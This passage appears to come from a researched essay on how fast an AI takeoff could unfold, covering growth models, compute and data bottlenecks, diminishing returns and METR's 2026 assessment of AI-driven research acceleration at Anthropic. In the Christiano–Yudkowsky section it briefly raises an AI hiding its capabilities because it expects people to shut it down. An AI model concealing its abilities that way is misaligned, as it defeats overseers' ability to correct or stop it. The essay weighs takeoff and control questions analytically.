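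Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the equation for any exponent above 1. If A begins by growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the asymptote is one year away with an exponent of 2, five years away with 1.2 and twenty years away with 1.05. So a takeoff can have an asymptote and still take decades.

Ord's objection is that the growth equation treats improvement as continuous, while AI improves in rounds. A company designs a model, trains it, and only then can the new model help with the next one. In Ord's version, A changes only at the end of each round, and the length of the round is the *generation time*. He proves that A has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

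- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- A grows without limit as the rounds go on.

A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, can produce only a finite total gain. If infinitely many rounds fit before some date and A eventually passes every level, it passes every level before that date.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If round *n* takes 1/*n* months, the rounds keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. If round *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> months instead, the total length is finite, and adding only 1/*n* to A in each round is enough for an asymptote. The objection doesn't apply to Solomonoff's example, because its generation time halves every round.

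The continuous version can be very misleading. Suppose each round takes a month and squares A, starting from 2. A is 4 after one round, 16 after two, and about 18 billion billion after six, but it stays finite however long this continues. Using the same monthly gain in a continuous equation makes A infinite after about three weeks, before the first round has finished.

Ord concludes that the default is growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, which doesn't occur in models with a fixed exponent r. He also notes that rising growth rates alone aren't a sign of an asymptote. If a measure of AI, A, grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, which is finite at every date.

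As Ord says, this is a strong result about asymptotes but a weaker one about safety. The squaring example has no asymptote but would still be unmanageable. Even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year. The result shifts attention from the size of the gain in each round to the length of the round, which the standard equation leaves out.

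### What a minimum training time does to a hard takeoff

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. They vary a lot between feedback loops. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training run of a model takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. He expects the loops that take seconds to run out of gains quickly if the model itself stays the same.

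If there is a limit to how short the rounds of research can get, he suggests that an intelligence explosion could go through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do the research, and the growth rate then rises as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a faster exponential, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months, or roughly 2,200 hours. Even one such run would take longer than the few hundred hours of Vinge's hard takeoff. If each training run took at least three weeks, ten rounds would take about seven months, even if people and AI systems did everything else instantly.

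A company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, since an equally capable model that needs half the compute can be trained in half the time. Forethought estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Shortening training runs to keep up with that pace would take one more doubling, for a total of about six. In the example where the first doubling takes six months, this has little effect, and ten doublings take 38 months instead of 35. The effect is much larger at r = 2, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software. With retraining, the pace doubles only after every two doublings, and ten doublings take 20 months instead of 12. The last five take three months instead of eleven days, so they no longer look like a hard takeoff.

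Those figures assume that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled what happens if AI research becomes fully automated suddenly, while runs are still long. The table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good in the model, for different strengths of the feedback loop:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
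|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Even the most extreme case with retraining takes more than three months, and none of these figures includes a minimum training time. Davidson and Houlden found that retraining hardly changed their results, but Ord doubts their assumption that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles, with no minimum.

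Whether training can keep getting shorter depends partly on how far a company can split up the work. Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the standard equation overstates how much extra researchers can speed up progress. With a constant λ, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a robot factory that hires an unlimited number of today's engineers. Its productivity would not double in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, build them and test them, often one after another. Training runs and experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

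Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use at once, and lets technology raise it. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the amount of AI labor, the standard result holds. If it rises faster than AI technology but more slowly than the labor, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

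A takeoff of a few hundred hours could still happen in two ways despite a minimum training time. In the first, the AI improves without a new training run, through better tools, cheaper operation or extra training on top of an existing model. Forethought accepts that such gains could allow a very fast takeoff, while Ord expects them to run out. In the second, a single run produces an enormous jump, as in the Vinge essay quoted by Gizmodo, where a research group's experiment suddenly works. Such a jump has little to do with recursive self-improvement, and models that extrapolate smooth trends can't be used to estimate its likelihood. Davidson and Houlden leave sudden changes like this out of their model, and warn that they may therefore be underestimating the extremes.

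### The argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky

The 2008 debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was largely about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

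Hanson's real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought that earlier bursts of mutual improvement had usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

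Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was special about AI. He put most weight on "recursivity", how quickly a competitor can use what it produces in its next round of work, and on cumulative advantage, where winning once makes it easier to win again. In his view, these explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and didn't see why AI systems should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

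Yudkowsky's emphasis on recursivity looks well chosen, because recursivity is close to what Ord now calls generation time. But his conclusion depends on the self-improvement loop being short, and the need to train large models has made it longer than it would be for a program rewriting its own code. Recent forecasts fit comfortably within the two-year jump he allowed for, but they give much less support to a jump of a week.

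Even if Hanson is right that progress takes thousands of small insights from a large community, a single firm might soon be able to run such a community itself. Davidson and Houlden start from a scenario in which one company has about 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. These might not work as well as a human community because, as Trammell points out, copies of the same model share the same biases. He suggests that one Einstein arguing with one Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, though he expects that AI teams could eventually be made more varied than human ones.

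Hanson also argued that information leaks keep competitors close together, and that information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry. Automation may partly reverse this because, as Trammell notes, AIs that do research presumably won't be tempted to leave a company and start a rival.

The 2008 debate treated the speed and locality of takeoff as separate questions, but a company's lead connects them. If the leading company is three months ahead and its takeoff lasts two weeks, it finishes before its nearest rival starts, as Yudkowsky expected. If the takeoff lasts a year, the rival starts its own nine months before the leader finishes. In most recent models, takeoff lasts months or years, which favors Hanson's view. However, Ord warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap in ability between a leader and a rival a few months behind. At ten times the usual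 pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, and the leader might use that time to prevent anyone from catching up.

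## What could slow the change down

A three-month lead matters most if a company can complete its takeoff in weeks, but the fastest forecasts leave out several things that might prevent such a fast takeoff. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and training needs data, some of which nobody has collected. The remaining problems get harder as the easier ones are solved, and the world outside the laboratory takes time to change.

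### Too few chips for too many researchers

AI research requires thinking to decide what to try and compute to try it. Automation would give a company a huge amount of thinking but no extra chips. How much the limit on chips would slow progress depends on how well thinking can replace compute, for example by designing better experiments or learning the same thing from smaller ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by some percentage, and that percentage is the elasticity. An elasticity above 1 means that plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input sets a limit. The standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

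Y = (½K<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

K is compute, L is research labor and Y is the pace of progress, each set to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula describes a job that is half experiments and half thinking, done one after the other. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the experiments still take half the original time, so with compute fixed, unlimited AI labor can at most double the pace. With an elasticity of 0.8, ρ is −0.25. The labor term then shrinks to nothing as L grows, which leaves (½)<sup>−4</sup>, so the pace can rise at most 16-fold.

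The table shows how these caps affect a takeoff. Its last column uses Davidson and Houlden's assumption that software now doubles every three months, and does not account for the growing difficulty of the problems.

| Elasticity | Cap on the pace, as a multiple of the starting pace | Ten software doublings at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 5 | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 16 | 8 weeks |
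| 0.833 | 32 | 4 weeks |
| 0.909 | About 1,000 | About a day |

A small difference in the elasticity determines whether there is a hard takeoff. A company also needs an enormous amount of labor to get near the higher caps. At an elasticity of 0.8, multiplying research labor by 900 makes progress only about eight times faster, the same speedup Davidson and Houlden guessed for a workforce of that size.

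Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time, and they measured how far the companies shifted toward it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies no cap.

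They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so much that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though compute itself was cheaper. On this version the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

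| Sample or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the left-hand column is below 1, which implies a cap of about 325. It is only about one standard error below 1, so it is weak evidence for a cap, but it is still a reason not to rely on the 2.58.

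A bigger problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research compute and final training runs took 10%. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed the same for a decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

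Compute can slow a takeoff even if it doesn't cap the speed of research. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is exactly 1, more labor always helps, but how much depends on labor's share of the work. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) put compute's share at about two-thirds, so a thousand times as much labor would make progress only ten times faster. They calculate that a compute share this large cuts the returns to AI research roughly threefold, to a level where progress slows down instead of accelerating.

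Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, but they mostly come from industries where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two. Automated research would change that ratio by a factor of thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. As algorithms improve, the same chips can also run more experiments on a model of a given ability.

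A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that efficiency doesn't help with those because the largest models grow too. Davidson answers that over the previous ten years, the number of such experiments the world's chips could support fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow. That is hard to reconcile with an elasticity near zero, but it doesn't rule out 0.7, since the companies were hiring quickly and the additional researchers would have offset part of the loss.

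Davidson's informed guess is that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds a cap below ten implausible after talking to AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. He gave a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

Companies can also raise the cap by buying more chips, since the cap in the formula is proportional to compute. Compute is practically fixed over a few weeks but can grow over ten years, so it limits a hard takeoff much more than a slow one.

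### Data that nobody has yet

AI learns quickly where a machine can check the answers. A company can have a model write and solve millions of math problems, keep the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in four hours by playing itself. But nobody can quickly check whether a twenty-year plan for a company is good, and much of what skilled people know has never been written down.

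Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks a data bottleneck would slow even an automated laboratory. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera, narrating the job and answering the AI's questions. Reed thinks the company would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt would fail, and people would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

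Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments where leading AI companies train their models, described a similar shortage. Designing an environment that teaches a model to resist attacks takes expert attackers, and there are few of them. He said that rushing the work just produces "slop".

Davidson replies that people need far less data than today's AI does. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, so a much more efficient way of learning must exist, and automated researchers might find it soon. An AI that learned this way could pick up law or medicine from a small sample of real cases. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design practice environments.

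The disagreement is about whether a general skill of learning carries over from one field to the next. Hanson (2026), in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, calls this one of the main points on which he and Yudkowsky have always differed. A country that trained its people only in math would have some very capable citizens, he writes, but would not get rich by selling math consulting. If he is right, each field needs its own data and effort, and AI could be superhuman at math and coding for years before it was much use elsewhere. Both sides expect AI to succeed at math, so that success can't settle the question.

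AI research is closer to coding than to running a company, so missing data may slow the self-improvement loop less than it slows everything else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms and are all the loop needs, from "broad" ones, which do other useful work. They think an acceleration confined to software, math and other easily checked work is more likely in the near term than a general one.

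### Harder problems

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that further progress gets harder as scientists understand intelligence better. *Lossy self-improvement* applies this idea to current AI. The exponent β represents the effect in the growth equation, and extra AI researchers may or may not be enough to outweigh it.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. In recent data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency leads to at least ten times as much effective research effort. A gain of that size adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For the loop to sustain itself, each point would have to make research about 15% more productive.

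The best available figure is about 9%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the estimated benefit was close to zero. At that rate, a tenfold gain in efficiency increases research effort about 3.7-fold, so each round of improvement helps the next one less than it would need to.

The fourfold figure comes from a survey, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Workers in another survey, by the AI evaluation group METR, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains instead, the loop would be three and a half to seven times too weak to sustain itself. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a similar estimate in September 2026, writing that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger.

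Naam argues more broadly that every input to AI research has diminishing returns. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reports that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6 times. If that relationship were a steady power law, doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times the tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress, and a shortage of chips might have held it down, so some of the apparent diminishing returns may be due to the compute bottleneck.

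Naam also looked at teams of AI agents. The usual models assume that adding researchers speeds up progress a lot. In a 2026 model by Alan Chan and colleagues, for example, progress speeds up 2.6-fold whenever the workforce doubles. Naam found that on hard problems the gains from larger teams look logarithmic at best, so going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds no more than going from ten to 100. About 10,000 agents working at once for 88 hours solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Naam grants that this is impressive, but it is unclear from the result how much the last 9,000 agents contributed. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data on large teams.

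The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas studied spending and found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Davidson's case for a fast takeoff also assumes this, so the dispute is over how much harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the evidence they reviewed that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

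These estimates are not a reliable guide to a laboratory where AI does everything, because they are for AI that assists human researchers and because a point on the index seems to be growing more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them also wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming.

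A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement may not last long. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. He divides the research gain that each improvement passes on to the next generation by the rate at which the problems get harder. Progress sustains itself while this number is above 1. In his main example, the difficulty grows without limit as a research approach nears its ceiling. If the number starts at 2.5 and the gain stays constant, it falls to 1 when the approach is 60% of the way to its ceiling, and the acceleration dies out from then on.

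Even while the number is above 1, the length of the development cycle limits how fast AI can improve. If the number is 2 and each cycle takes three months, the effect of an extra improvement can at most double every three months, however many researchers the company has.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose a training run has two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. Total efficiency nearly doubles, then stops improving unless AI can improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", and it could look the same as the start of a takeoff.

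### Vinge's logarithm

Vinge proposed the harshest version of diminishing returns, partly as a joke. Under his law, the greatest possible effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. In an April 2005 talk, he called it "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that chips keep improving exponentially.

Under this law, software on hardware a million times as powerful is only twice as effective as software on hardware a thousand times as powerful. Doubling the effectiveness again takes hardware a trillion times as powerful. Exponential progress in chips therefore produces only linear progress in software.

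Vinge included the law in a scenario called "Legacy Software Forever", in which programs become more bloated and less useful, huge projects fail, and software eventually becomes too poor to support research on better chips. Hardware then levels off too, so the self-improvement loop runs in reverse. He set his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* thousands of years after such a standstill. In a September 2005 talk, he used the law to answer what might happen if the Singularity didn't, although he still thought the Singularity was the most likely future short of a catastrophe.

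Current data resemble his law more than one might expect. Scores on the Epoch index have risen nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Whether this slows self-improvement depends on how much useful work each point adds. If each point adds a fixed amount, self-improvement runs down. If each point raises useful work by a fixed percentage, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and useful work grows as a power of compute. The estimate of 9% per point assumes a fixed percentage. That assumption may not hold, but the reported gains from AI in research have grown faster than they would if each point added a fixed amount.

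### The slightly worse version

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* gives a more general reason to expect gradual change. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains it, anyone who can build an impressive thing this year could probably have built a slightly less impressive version last year. That version would have been useful too, so someone would have built it and the world would have begun to change. An AI that can transform the economy should therefore come after one that can transform it a little less. Most technologies have developed this way, and British output looks like a smooth curve even through the Industrial Revolution.

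Yudkowsky answered that a curve can look smooth in hindsight, once people know what to measure, and still take everyone by surprise. If an AI's IQ tripled every year, its rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 would change society completely, even though the rate of progress was the same.

He also doubted that people would see the slightly worse versions at work. Regulators can hold up imperfect self-driving cars for years, but someone could build a dangerous AI in secret without their approval. An AI that expected people to shut it down might hide how capable it was. Some inventions also have a threshold, such as the nuclear bomb, which a country either has or doesn't have. His example from biology is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Brains had been growing for a very long time before language, mathematics and spaceships appeared almost at once.

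The steady rise of the Epoch index supports Christiano's view of how capability grows. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's point about thresholds, because a smooth score doesn't show when a machine can first do something decisive. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The argument makes a jump from feeble to superhuman AI in a single experiment less likely, which counts against the scenario in Vinge's *IEEE Spectrum* essay. But it doesn't imply a minimum time between versions, so a takeoff without such a jump could still be hard.

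### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. Firms have to reorganize their work around a new technology, workers have to learn it, and institutions have to decide what to allow.

The economist Charles Jones treats their view as one end of a range in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future") (Jones 2026), the Chinese version of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. His growth model, described earlier, falls between that view and explosive growth. Most production needs many tasks done together, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest, like weak links in a chain. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, semiconductors and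 the Internet. Jones thinks AI could eventually push growth above 5% by automating nearly all the weak links, but that this could take decades.

Firms seem to be changing slowly so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. New ideas may also stay with a few firms. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that the most productive companies have been pulling away from their competitors. Coey gives a partial reply in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, expecting strong incentives to direct innovation at exactly the tasks that slow everything else down.

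Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Slow adoption may limit economic growth, but it can't do much to slow a takeoff inside a laboratory. The self-improvement loop needs an AI that is good at AI research, and the company that builds one can use it for that research the day it is ready.

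Slow adoption can still slow AI research by reducing its funding. Companies buy their chips largely with investors' money, and investors may provide less if customers are slow to adopt AI. Voters can limit compute more directly by opposing data centers. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Both effects take years to limit compute.

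### Weeks, years or decades

A takeoff could finish in a few hundred hours only if these constraints had little effect. With an elasticity of 0.7, the figure often cited for American manufacturing, a takeoff of a few weeks would instead take about six months, and the data problem would add several years if Reed is right. But companies can buy chips and collect data in the meantime, so the constraints weaken. They could stretch a takeoff from weeks to years, but it would last decades only if something else, such as a shortage of electricity or money, also stopped the growth of compute.

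Diminishing returns alone could stretch the takeoff over decades, depending on how much software has to improve between the first human-level system and superintelligence. Suppose the returns parameter is 0.8, so that progress slows down even with AI doing the research, and software efficiency first doubles in three months. A thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, then takes about five years. A millionfold gain, or twenty doublings, takes about 25, which would be a soft takeoff in Vinge's 2003 sense. Nobody knows how many doublings superintelligence would require.

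Slow adoption is the factor most likely to stretch the change over decades, but it would mostly slow the change in the economy. Vinge measured takeoff by how long the passage to superhuman control takes, so slow adoption could also make takeoff soft in his sense, provided machines gain control only as fast as people hand it to them.

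## What the evidence of 2026 shows about the pace

Most estimates of bottlenecks and diminishing returns come from surveys, wage data and economic models, because AI companies rarely let outsiders see how fast their research is going. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let the evaluation group METR do so. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data to find out whether its progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

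### What METR saw and measured

METR conducted its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* between 12 August and 29 October and published it on 5 November. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, figures on staff, compute and code output, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the arrangement. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and two of its researchers collected data and did some of the analysis.

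Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which also draws on other evidence, judges that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

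Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. A company can train several models at once, so these dates don't mean that a round of self-improvement now takes a month or two.

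### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Toby Ord thinks the same scores could mean a smaller speed-up. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If one allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers this the strongest objection to the report. The 1.4 figure is within METR's overall range but just below the interval for the index.

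The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had reached its conclusion mainly for other reasons, and that the test scores were the only part of its reasoning Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and sets of tests, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of around two.

The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or might have tuned its models less closely to the tests than they had. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the doubling is a recovery from a slow start. METR acknowledges in its summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that the company's growth rate in 2023–2025 may have been unusually low.

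The whole industry may have sped up as well. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This supports the claim that progress is faster, but it also means a new kind of model can speed up progress without AI contributing to the research.

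The index covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and AI's progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. But the index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in scores on math tests, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

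METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted so long. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

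The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, about when Claude could first write code unaided for hours, which is consistent with Claude contributing to it. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter of it by August, though still under human supervision. Most of Claude's help is less dramatic. One researcher described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

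The staff's estimates are much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individual workers doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

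An earlier METR note shows how hard it is to get from one kind of speed to the other. Anthropic's code output had risen eightfold, and METR (2026) published one author's attempt to work out what this meant for research, though others at the organization disagreed with it. The note describes two situations that would both produce the eightfold rise:

- Coding and other research work can't replace each other. Researchers code at least 23 times as fast, so they need only about a third of their old coding time and spend the rest on whatever is holding them up. They become 2.75 times as productive overall.
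- Coding can replace almost any other work. Researchers code only 4.2 times as fast, but spend almost twice as much of their time on it.

The elasticity formula from the last section gives a similar result for the whole company. The table assumes that labor and compute have equal weights, that compute is fixed and that no effort is duplicated.

| Elasticity | Labor needed to make progress 1.8 times as fast | Pace if labor really rose 12-fold | Cap on the pace |
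|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 times | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times | 2.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.5 | None |

If the 12-fold estimate is right, a 1.8-fold speed-up implies that compute is already a tight limit, and more AI labor would add almost nothing until Anthropic got more chips. If labor has really grown only three- or fourfold, the limit is much looser and the pace could still rise a lot. METR's doubts about the polls favor the lower estimate, as does its May survey of AI users, who reported a median speed gain of three times (METR, 2026). But the calculation is rough, and the poll was about a model that staff had only just begun to use, while the progress was measured over a year.

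METR looked directly for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, compute for training or experiments, or data would significantly slow progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view had changed several times as more information came in. A company with no bottleneck now could also hit one later, since a supply of chips that is adequate at twice the old pace may be far too small at eight times.

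### What Anthropic removed

The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material, and they did. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so even an outsider with the full text might not reach the same conclusion.

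Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine.

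In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report overlooked that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was true but did not show how close the figure was to two. METR's review, quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

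Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of AI progress in one year. Before reaching it, the company plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything in its AI development. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it has now crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications, but didn't say what it would do.

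The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds little to METR's measurement. Anthropic also had mixed incentives, because rapid progress might attract investors but meeting the threshold commits the company to expensive precautions.

### Test scores and everyday work

Ramez Naam, whose estimate of the self-improvement loop was among the most skeptical, thinks the tests mislead people about what AI can do. Forecasters often measure AI by how long the tasks it can do would take a person, and extrapolate to tasks lasting years by 2027. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's records of the tasks AI does inside those companies. Naam found that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

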